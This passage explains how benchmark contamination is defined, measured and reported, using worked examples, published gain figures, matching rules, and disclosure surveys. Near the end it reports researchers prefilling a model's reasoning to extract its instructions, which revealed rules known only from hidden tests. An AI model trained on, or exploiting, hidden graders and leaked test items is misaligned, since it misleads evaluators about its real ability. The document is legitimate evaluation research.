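Applying a definition of "seen" removes some groups of items and rescales the shares of the remaining groups so that they add up to 1. The table shows an invented benchmark of 1,000 items. The model answers 600 correctly, so its score on the full benchmark is 60.0%.

| Group | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Score without this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
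| Copied word for word in training | 100 | 90 | 90% | 510 / 900 = 56.7% |
| Reworded in training | 200 | 150 | 75% | 360 / 700 = 51.4% |
| Only the task format is familiar | 300 | 180 | 60% | 180 / 400 = 45.0% |
| Nothing in common with training | 400 | 180 | 45% | – |

A study could report any of four figures, from 45.0% to 60.0%, as the model's score on unseen items. Even the full 60.0% would qualify under dataset disjointness if the copies were in the pretraining text and the study applied the rule only to fine-tuning.

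Each group's share of the benchmark matters as much as the model's accuracy on it. If the benchmark had 10 copies instead of 100, and accuracy on the copies and on everything else stayed the same, removing the copies would lower the score by only 0.3 points. Real accuracy gaps between groups can also be much wider than in this example, as Lewis and colleagues' results for BART showed.

### What a drop measures

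*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* calls the full score minus the score on the clean subset the "estimated performance gain". If *p* is the share of items flagged as seen, then

gain = *S*<sub>full</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub> = *p* (*S*<sub>flagged</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>)

In the invented benchmark, the gain is 3.3 points if only copies count as seen, 8.6 if rewordings count too, and 15.0 if familiar formats also count.

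Despite its name, this figure equals the benefit of exposure only if the flagged items are no easier or harder than the clean ones. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the score the model would have got on the flagged items if it had never trained on them. The gain then has two parts:

gain = *p* (*S*<sub>flagged</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>) + *p* (*S*<sub>0</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>)

The first part is the effect of exposure, and the second is the difference in difficulty. Suppose the 100 copied items are easy and the model would have answered 80% of them correctly without exposure. Exposure added 0.1 × (90 − 80) = 1 point, and the other 2.3 points come from easier questions. If the copied items are hard and the model would have answered only 40% correctly without exposure, exposure added 5 points, so the estimated gain of 3.3 points is too small.

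Published figures suggest that differences in difficulty can be large. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* lists approximate gains from earlier model releases, and some are negative. FLAN scored about 10.6 points higher on the clean subset of one benchmark than on the whole benchmark, and GPT-3 scored about 9.8 points higher on the clean subset of another. Training on test material is unlikely to have hurt the models that much. The clean items were probably easier, or there were too few of them for a reliable score.

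*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran into the same problem in a controlled experiment. It inserted answers to different groups of benchmark questions into training data, repeating some groups more often than others. After much further training, the group repeated least still showed a significant effect, but the groups repeated an intermediate number of times did not. The paper suggests that the groups of questions differed from the start.

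Small clean subsets make scores noisier. A score *S* on *N* items has a standard error of about √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*). A score of 45% on 400 items therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. With 40 items, the interval is about 15 points either way, which is wide enough to hide most of the differences in the invented benchmark.

Wrong labels usually shrink the gap. If a search finds only half of the 100 copies, the other half stay in the clean subset and the gain falls from 3.3 points to 1.6. If it finds all the copies but also flags 100 items that share nothing with the training data, the gain is 1.9. A small gain may therefore mean that exposure had little effect or that the search was poor.

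### Which matching rules find the largest gaps

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* compares four text-matching rules by the gains they produce, assuming that a good rule flags items that helped the model. Three of the rules resemble those used for PaLM, Llama 3 and Llama 2, which add up all of an item's matches. The fourth, "longest match", counts only the longest single match, so several stock phrases from different web pages can't add up to a high score.

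The study covers 13 benchmarks and seven models: four Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three smaller Pythia models. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest value of

*z* = gain / (*σ* / √*N*)

where *N* is the number of clean items and *σ* is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark. In the invented benchmark, *z* is about 2.0 when only copies count as seen and 6.1 when everything but the last group does.

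Longest match detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule that detected a significant gain on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH or the programming benchmark MBPP. Runs of 8 tokens worked better than runs of 10, 13 or 20, and counting text that appeared even once in training worked better than requiring several appearances. Allowing mismatches inside a match, as Llama 2's rule does, made almost no difference.

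These settings greatly affect the result. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, longer runs gave the largest Llama model a gain of at most about 4 points, while the best settings gave at least 10. That model's largest gains were 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. The Pythia models' gains were smaller, mostly between 2 and 8 points.

The best cut-offs for the largest Llama model were low, ranging from 5% of an item's tokens on BIG-Bench Hard to 24% on HellaSwag, whereas PaLM's developers required 70% of n-grams. In an item of 160 tokens, a single 8-token match reaches 5%. Such a short match can still be informative. One GSM8K problem asks about the wheels on 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and its longest match in the training data was a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, so the training data may have included a variant of the problem. Of the four Llama models,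 only the two largest solved it.

But choosing the cut-off with the strongest result can make chance differences look like gains, and a rule that happens to flag easy items will also produce apparent gains. The researchers acknowledge the second problem and describe all their results as correlational. They also question some of the matches on HellaSwag and PIQA, where a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. If a phrase from the correct answer appeared in the training data, even in unrelated text, it could make that answer more probable.

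The method can't assess a rule that flags nearly every item, because too few clean items remain. It also treats matches with no measurable benefit as false alarms. For the Pythia models, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of some benchmarks but found no significant gain. Those models may have been trained on real test items but been too small to memorize them.

### Testing the same items with and without exposure

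Researchers can remove differences in difficulty by testing models with different exposure on the same items. Spiesberger and colleagues did this when they trained models on duplicates, and the before-and-after comparison of BART models on "unmemorisable" items also used the same questions both times.

*How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to search. In zero-shot retrieval, a model trained on one collection of search queries ranks documents for queries from another. Developers often train on MS MARCO and ORCAS, which together contain over 10 million web queries, and test on Robust04, which has 250 topics and a collection of old news articles. The paper found near-duplicates of 69% of the Robust04 topics in the training queries.

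They trained five models on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. Some sets contained no leaked queries, some contained 1,000 examples based on near-duplicates, and some contained 1,000 examples from Robust04 itself. The table gives a score for the quality of each model's top ten results on Robust04, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No leaked queries | Near-duplicate queries | Examples from the test |
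|---|---|---|---|
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 |
| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 |

Near-duplicates raised KNRM's score but lowered the other four models' scores, two of them significantly. One likely reason is that the models trained on near-duplicate queries paired with web pages, not with the news articles they had to rank in the test. Fröbe and colleagues also point to the age of the articles, which date from 1989 to 1996, while the MS MARCO pages date from 2018. On a benchmark with articles from 2012 to 2017, near-duplicates raised all five scores, though most of the gains were not significant.

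Even small effects can change a ranking. Duet beats KNRM when neither has trained on leaked queries, but KNRM trained with near-duplicates beats Duet trained without them. The effects shrank as leaked examples made up a smaller share of the training data, which is the more realistic case.

The number of copies also matters when a model has to write out a full answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies did about as well as those trained on none, but at around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum.

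Most definitions would count a MATH problem as seen once a model had trained on one copy of it, even though one copy barely changed accuracy. Token prediction was a more sensitive measure. Almost all the models trained on a single copy predicted the solutions' tokens better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated was possible with any amount of training that excluded the test problems. That estimate extrapolates from five small models to unlimited computing power, so it is much less certain than the measured scores.

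Long solutions are harder to recite, because one wrong token can send a model off course. In the simplest case, the probability of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens is roughly

*P*(*T*) ≈ e<sup>−*ET*</sup>

where *E* is the average error per token. If *E* is 0.01, a model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. With enough copies, the error keeps falling as the solution goes on, and the model can recite even long solutions.

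Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, has a similar effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models trained on few copies of the test items, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on many. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model on the same seen items at different temperatures and disagree about whether exposure had helped.

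Later training changes the effect again. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set made models better at predicting the test solutions if they had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but worse if they had trained on more. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the heavily exposed models were learning to generalise while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

Models can also forget test items during pretraining. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that models with up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget items they had seen 144 times when the training data exceeded five times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* also found forgetting, but in its experiment 144 repetitions still had a significant effect after further training on five times the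 Chinchilla amount. An item from early in a long training run may therefore count as seen under a text-matching rule yet have little effect on the score.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 programming tasks whose answers were impossible to work out. Each task came with a unique code and four possible values, and an arbitrary private list determined which value was correct. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task could then be tested with one adapter that was trained on its answer and one that wasn't.

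Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. These gains are small considering that each adapter had trained on every answer in its half 64 times. They come entirely from recall, since the models had no other way to find the answers, whereas a model may be able to solve ordinary test questions without having seen them. The experiment covers only fine-tuning, and because it used one adapter for each half, it doesn't measure how much the gains would vary between training runs.

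### Rewording the question

A high score that depends on memorised wording should fall when the wording changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, even for models that had trained on 316 copies of the original problems. Accuracy fell this far because the models were too small to solve such problems without memorising them.

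In Singh's experiment, by contrast, exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names of the data fields or tables changed. But every version kept the unique code that the model had learned to link to the answer. Recall can therefore survive rewording if a distinctive cue remains, but a reworded ordinary question may not keep such a cue.

Evaluators can run rewording tests without access to the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a test of six models on 100 MMLU questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an "indirect" version that described the main subjects instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

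The drop is weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect question adds a step because the model must first work out what the description refers to. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes into the paraphrases, or wording that suited it. Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, while four of the other five models did worse. With 100 questions, the confidence interval for a single score is about 10 points either way. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions, but averaging the original scores by subject gives 66.0% instead of 61.5%.

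Some researchers also treat a higher score after rewording as suspicious. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 questions, using rewritten versions with details removed and irrelevant text added. When given eight such versions of each question, 10 models scored higher than when given one faithful version. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fragments of the question trigger memories of the benchmark.

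A simpler explanation is that eight versions together contain more of the original question than any one of them, and give the model several chances to understand it. In the fairest comparison, between one damaged version and one faithful version, only 5 of the 12 models did better on the damaged one. Across all the models, 112 wrong answers became right and 150 right answers became wrong, as you would expect if damaging a question makes it harder.

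### Four scores on StrategyQA

Comparisons between published models often use different definitions of "unseen" for different models. For example, Hartill and colleagues compared their model's score on StrategyQA with published results for other models. Random guessing would score 50% on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

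| Model | Parameters | Score | Help during the test | What training excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0++ | 11 billion | 54.4% | None listed | NLI datasets and BIG-bench's novel tasks, including StrategyQA, from instruction tuning |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 55.4% | Five worked examples | Not stated in the comparison |
| UnifiedQA v2 | 11 billion | 57.9% | None listed | Not stated in the comparison |
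| Hartill and colleagues' model | 440 million | 58.9% | Passages retrieved from Wikipedia | StrategyQA, from fine-tuning |

Hartill and colleagues describe the other models as being in a "similar unseen setting", but they state exclusions only for their own model. Their rule excluded StrategyQA but allowed BoolQ, another dataset of yes-or-no questions, so a rule like FLAN's, which excludes whole task clusters, would probably count StrategyQA as seen for their model. Neither their exclusions nor T0++'s cover pretraining. PaLM's result is few-shot, so it isn't zero-shot under any of the usual definitions.

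The highest and lowest of the four scores are only 4.5 points apart, and other choices changed scores by at least that much. Without the retrieved passages, Hartill and colleagues' model scored 53.9%, which would be the lowest of the four. An earlier version of their model, trained on fewer datasets, scored 48.4% with retrieval, below chance, because it often answered with something other than "yes" or "no". Adding "Yes or no -" to the start of each question raised its score to 54.9%.

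## How do researchers report benchmarks that are partly seen?

A single StrategyQA score doesn't show which definition of "unseen" was used. Researchers who know that a benchmark is partly seen can label it, report separate scores for its seen and unseen parts, adjust or mark the headline score, or leave the benchmark out. They can also publish measurements of the overlap and let readers decide how much it matters.

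### A label for the whole benchmark

Hartill and colleagues labelled two datasets, ARC-DA and Musique, "partially seen", for different reasons. They reported the results for both in a separate table.

ARC-DA contains questions from the ARC science tests, reworded to make sense without answer options. The model's training data included the multiple-choice version of ARC. The researchers still counted ARC-DA as partly unseen because its format was new to the model and they used only its test split.

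Musique combines simple questions from other datasets into questions that take several facts to answer. Hartill and colleagues trained their model on Musique's training set, so the dataset counts as seen under dataset disjointness. However, they tested the model on the development set, which Musique's designers had built so that no component question, answer or passage matched the corresponding part of any training item. The model had therefore been trained on questions of the same form, but not on the exact questions in the test.

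They then trained a second version of the model on 14 more datasets, which paired training questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Some of the added examples came from Musique's training set, but none came from ARC-DA. The table shows results when the researchers supplied the right passages for each test question.

| Benchmark | Without the added data | With the added data |
|---|---|---|
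| ARC-DA (accuracy) | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| Musique (F1) | 60.8 | 43.8 |

The added Musique examples lowered the Musique score because the model often repeated the answer to a similar training question. This mistake is likely because Musique's training set has 19,938 questions but only 2,057 different answers, and questions with the same answer tend to have similar wording. When Hartill and colleagues kept only the added examples with unique answers, the score recovered by 10.6 points, to 54.4.

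Both versions of the model had trained on Musique, so the label "partially seen" applies equally to the scores of 60.8 and 43.8. Readers can tell from the label that a score needs careful interpretation, but not whether the overlap raised the score or how large its effect was.

### Separate scores for seen and unseen

Image researchers often report two scores. *Primitive Generation and Semantic-related Alignment for Universal Zero-Shot Segmentation* (He, Ding and Jiang, 2023) distinguishes zero-shot learning, which tests a model only on unseen classes, from generalized zero-shot learning, which tests it on seen and unseen classes together. The paper's task, dividing a picture into regions and naming each one, is generalized because most pictures contain several classes of object. The training pictures contained no unseen classes, but the model received numerical representations of those classes'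 meanings.

The combined test exposes a common weakness of classifiers trained only on seen classes, which tend to give every object a seen label. Such a classifier might call a zebra a horse. A test limited to unseen classes would not reveal this mistake, because "horse" would not be one of the possible answers.

Let *S* be a model's accuracy on seen classes and *U* its accuracy on unseen ones. Xian and colleagues, who found ImageNet classes among supposedly unseen animals, summarised the two with the harmonic mean:

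*H* = 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*)

If a model scores 80% on seen classes (*S*) and 40% on unseen ones (*U*), the harmonic mean (*H*) is 53.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Improving the weaker score raises *H* more. Raising *U* to 60% lifts *H* to 68.6%, while raising *S* to 100% lifts it only to 57.1%.

This summary suits image classes better than leaked test questions. Someone who wants a model to recognise zebras usually wants it to recognise horses too, so a high score on seen classes is a real achievement. A high score on leaked questions may only reflect recall, but it still raises *H*. In the example, a model that went from 80% to 100% by memorising answers would gain almost four points in *H*.

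Researchers can report separate scores for the seen and unseen questions. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, used AI models to turn tutorial videos into a reference book that a model could consult when answering questions. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions from the videos used to write and correct the book, and on questions from other videos.

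| Subject | Model and book | Questions from videos used for the book | Questions from other videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Without the book | 53.1% | 57.6% |
| Chess | With the book | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| Photoshop | Without the book | 38.4% | 21.2% |
| Photoshop | With the book | 98.7% | 49.7% |

A combined score for all the Photoshop questions would be about 74%, which describes neither group well. But the two separate scores don't isolate the effect of having seen a video. Without the book, the model already scored 17 points lower on the second group, so part of the later 49-point gap is probably because those questions are harder.

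Separate scores are also useful because training can help with some tasks and harm others. Wei and colleagues applied their instruction tuning to models of five sizes. It raised average results on held-out tasks for the two largest models (68 and 137 billion parameters) but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. An average that included the training tasks could have hidden that loss.

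### Clean subsets and asterisks

GPT-3's developers recalculated each benchmark's score without the items their text search had flagged. The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. The developers examined six groups of benchmarks more closely and put asterisks beside the results for PIQA and Winograd.

The search flagged 29% of the items in PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. The score was 3 points lower without them, so GPT-3 must have done about 10 points better on the flagged items than on the others (0.29 × 10 ≈ 3). PIQA came out after the developers had collected their training data, but that data included some of the web pages PIQA's writers had used. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop even though it could memorise much less. The developers therefore suspected that the copied items were simply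 easier, but they couldn't prove it, so they added the asterisk.

The search flagged 45% of the Winograd items, and the score fell by 2.6% when those items were removed. The developers found 132 of the Winograd items in the training data, in a different format from the one used in the test.

The developers therefore used the same mark for a benchmark on which they doubted that memorisation had helped and for one whose puzzles they had found in the training data. They treated LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, differently, mentioning the overlap when they discussed the result. The overlap was substantial and real, but the clean score was within 0.5% of the full one.

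Removing flagged items can also create a false sign of contamination. In GPT-3's anagram tests, the search flagged words such as "kayak", which reads the same backwards. These were the easiest items, so removing them made the test harder and lowered the score. The search also flagged nearly every item in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, leaving too few for a useful comparison.

Later developers also published clean scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI discarded flagged items and recalculated GPT-4's results. Alibaba did the same for Qwen2. It excluded a test item from the clean subset if the item had a 13-gram match with a training text, but it removed the training text only if the two also shared a longer sequence of words.

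An asterisk is easy to understand and sits beside the number it qualifies, but it is easily left out when another paper copies the score.

### Grades and zero credit

Some researchers measure how much of each test item's text matches the training data. *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* uses this share to sort items into four overlapping groups: "clean" (below 20%), "not clean" (at least 20%), "not dirty" (below 80%) and "dirty" (at least 80%). The paper treats a benchmark as possibly affected by contamination only if the model does worse on the clean items than on the rest and better on the dirty items than on the rest. Requiring both signs makes a chance result less likely, but both could still appear if items with more matching text are easier.

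*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) grades whole benchmarks. It tests four base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned into assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contains some solved examples and a test question. The researchers let the model continue writing after its answer and check whether it produces other questions from the same benchmark.

An item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, any options or passage, and the reference answer, none of which appeared in the prompt. The output may differ from the original only in capitalization and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base met this standard repeatedly. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including the typo "examble".

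The paper marks each benchmark with up to five symbols according to the share of its items that leaked:

| Share leaked | Symbols | Examples for ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | None | MMLU-Pro (0.4%), HellaSwag (0%) |
| 5% to below 20% | One | MMLU (6.9%), MBPP (9.2%) |
| 20% to below 40% | Two | GPQA (34.6%) |
| 40% to below 60% | Three | None |
| 60% to below 80% | Four | None |
| 80% or more | Five | HumanEval (96.3%), OpenBookQA (85.4%), GSM8K (80.1%) |

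WinoGrande gets no symbols, although 12.6 to 14.4% of its items met the standard for every model. Its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a match may not be evidence of leakage.

A benchmark without symbols may still have been in the training data, since a model can train on an item without being able to recite it. The grade also depends on the exact answer required. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval with more tests, but its leakage rate for ERNIE is only 6.1%, probably because many of its reference solutions are different, and a different solution doesn't count as a match even if it works.

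The paper then calculates an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items the same. For a benchmark with *N* items,

*A* = (number of correct answers to items that did not leak) / *N*

The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Full score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
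| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It may not be the weakest model, because it would probably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. If the test found all the leakage and leakage never lowers a score, each model's score without leakage lies between its two figures. ERNIE's range contains the other three models' ranges, so it could be the best of the four or the worst.

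The clean-subset method would give a very different result. If *p* is the share of items that leaked, the score on the remaining items is *A* / (1 − *p*). The last column below applies this formula to ERNIE's published figures.

| Benchmark | Leaked | Full score | Anti-Hack score | Score on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | about 97 |
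| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 86 |

On HumanEval, 158 of the 164 problems leaked, and ERNIE solved the other six. A clean-subset report would therefore show no drop, while the Anti-Hack score falls by 96 points. The clean-subset method assumes that ERNIE had not seen those six problems, which is hard to believe when it could recite nearly all the rest. The Anti-Hack score assumes that ERNIE would have failed every problem it had seen. It is most useful as a cautious lower estimate, as the paper intends, and is most informative for models that lose little. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models keep almost all of their scores even when every leaked problem counts as a failure.

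### Leaving a benchmark out

When almost all of a benchmark is in the training data, no useful clean subset remains. GPT-3's developers found this with the Children's Book Test and four Wikipedia-based tests, so they left out all five results they had planned to report. To measure how well the model predicted text, they relied mainly on Penn Tree Bank, which was old enough to be unaffected.

Dropping a benchmark prevents a misleading score, but readers can no longer compare the model with earlier ones on that test. Readers also need to know why the result is missing, because a developer could leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly. GPT-3's developers listed the benchmarks they dropped and explained why.

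### Tables of similarity

A study can also publish how closely its test items resemble its training data. Zhao and colleagues did this for their 110 chess questions. They compared each one with the 174 questions they had used to improve the reference book and with 2,564 subtitle chunks from the training videos. They recorded each test question's highest similarity to any item in each group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

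| Measure | Closest training question: average (90th percentile) | Closest subtitle chunk: average (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared two-word phrases | 0.295 (0.452) | 0.208 (0.286) |
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.389 (0.468) | 0.184 (0.219) |
| Shared words and phrases, with more weight on rare ones | 0.210 (0.288) | 0.100 (0.131) |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.419 (0.574) | 0.426 (0.513) |

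The last measure also accounts for which words tend to occur together, so it can detect some similarity between texts with different wording. Zhao and colleagues treat a score of 0.8 as the sign of a near-duplicate, and no test question reached it on any measure.

The table is good evidence that the test questions weren't copied from the training material. It is weaker evidence that they weren't reworded from it, because three of the measures depend directly on shared words, so a reworded question could score well below 0.8. The averages and 90th percentiles also don't show the few closest pairs, which are the most informative for judging whether any question leaked.

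The "unseen" verdict has two other limits. The test videos cover the same 12 chess openings as the training videos, so even unseen questions are about seen topics. The table also doesn't cover the pretraining of the models that answered the questions, and they may have seen the videos then, since all of them are on YouTube. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison partly solves the second problem, because they tested each model with and without the book. GPT-5.2 scored 37.3% without the book and 64.5% with it, and anything it had learned about the videos in pretraining was available both times.

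### What developers disclose

Most of these methods require access to the training data, so readers depend on what developers choose to publish. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers by searching papers, technical reports and company websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". They read what they found and gave each developer a score.

A developer scored 1 if it met either of two conditions:

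- Its training data was public, so that anyone could measure the overlap.
- It reported the overlap for public benchmarks on which it gave results, with enough detail to be meaningful and a clear description of the method.

Otherwise it scored 0. Filtering the training data could satisfy the second condition, because it implies an overlap of zero.

Of the nine developers that scored 1, four had released their data and five had published an analysis. Among the other 21, Google had published something about Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave too little detail about the method, and the other 20 had published no analysis. Zhang and colleagues contacted every developer that had scored 0 to give it a chance to respond. Three of the nine that scored 1 (Writer, Alibaba and Apple) published or clarified their information only after the researchers asked.

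Even the five published analyses varied in which benchmarks they covered.

| Developer and model | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Overlap for 6 of the 8 public benchmarks on which it reported results |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Overlap for 15 benchmarks |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Overlap for 8 of 14 benchmarks |
| Writer, Palmyra X | Overlap for 27 test sets, with some overlap found in 13 |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence | Results on 24 benchmarks, with training data filtered for 12 of them |

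The survey's standard is lenient because it doesn't depend on how well a developer's method works. Treating filtered data as having zero overlap is especially lenient, because text filters miss most semantic duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their results. They give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI had reported that the model did well on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination. Others later found that it solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones. Overlap figures would have helped readers judge whether the older problems were in the training data.

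They weigh four alternatives to disclosure. Three are private tests, newly written tests and canary strings, whose weaknesses are described above. The fourth is to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. A researcher can:

- give a model a dataset's name and the start of an item, and see whether it completes the item
- check how many words in an item the model finds very unlikely, because unfamiliar text should contain a few
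- test whether the model favours the order in which a benchmark's items were published

These tests need no access to the training data, but a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorised. Some also work only if an item appeared many times in that data. Zhang and colleagues therefore see them as a way to check a developer's figures, not as a replacement for disclosure.

They also proposed a way to measure overlap without making private data public. Outside researchers would supply the test items and the code. The developer would run the code on its own data and return separate overlap scores for each item's question and answer. The outside researchers would then publish totals for each benchmark. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which Zhang and colleagues blame on a lack of incentives for developers to be open.

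Of the developers that failed the survey, Anthropic and NVIDIA have since described the filters they used for newer models, while Google has mentioned its own without giving details.

These mostly describe how the developer cleaned its training data. They don't report how much of each benchmark remained in that data, the figure Zhang and colleagues asked for. K2-Horizon's developers came closer by searching for items from 208 benchmarks.

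Small projects can also report their contamination checks in useful detail. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small language model trained on a single graphics processor. The paper lists the six benchmarks in its filter, gives the matching rule and reports that the final check removed 23 training examples: 11 that overlapped with ARC-Challenge, 6 with HellaSwag and 6 with PIQA. It adds that the filtering doesn't prove there is zero contamination. The counts are of training examples, so they don't show how many test items were affected.

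### Reports from outside researchers

When developers disclose little, outside researchers sometimes publish the evidence, as they did with ERNIE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This benchmark gives a model a task to complete on a computer and checks the result with tests the model can't see.

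The researchers wrote the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. On 34 of 66 tasks, the list included a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 of 66 for the previous model, Kimi K3. When the models worked normally, this happened on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Choral voice ranges are standard textbook material, so this case alone could reflect knowledge of music. The large difference between the two models is harder to explain that way, although a more capable model may also be better at guessing what a test will check. An automatic judge counted the rules, and each model had only one attempt per task.

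If the model trained on the hidden tests, the benchmark is partly seen, but searching the training data for the published task descriptions would miss this. A disclosure would have to cover the hidden tests, and the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

The same paper reports scores for 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and for versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain all of the 15.8- and 13.3-point drops. Testing a model known not to have trained on the original tasks would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.
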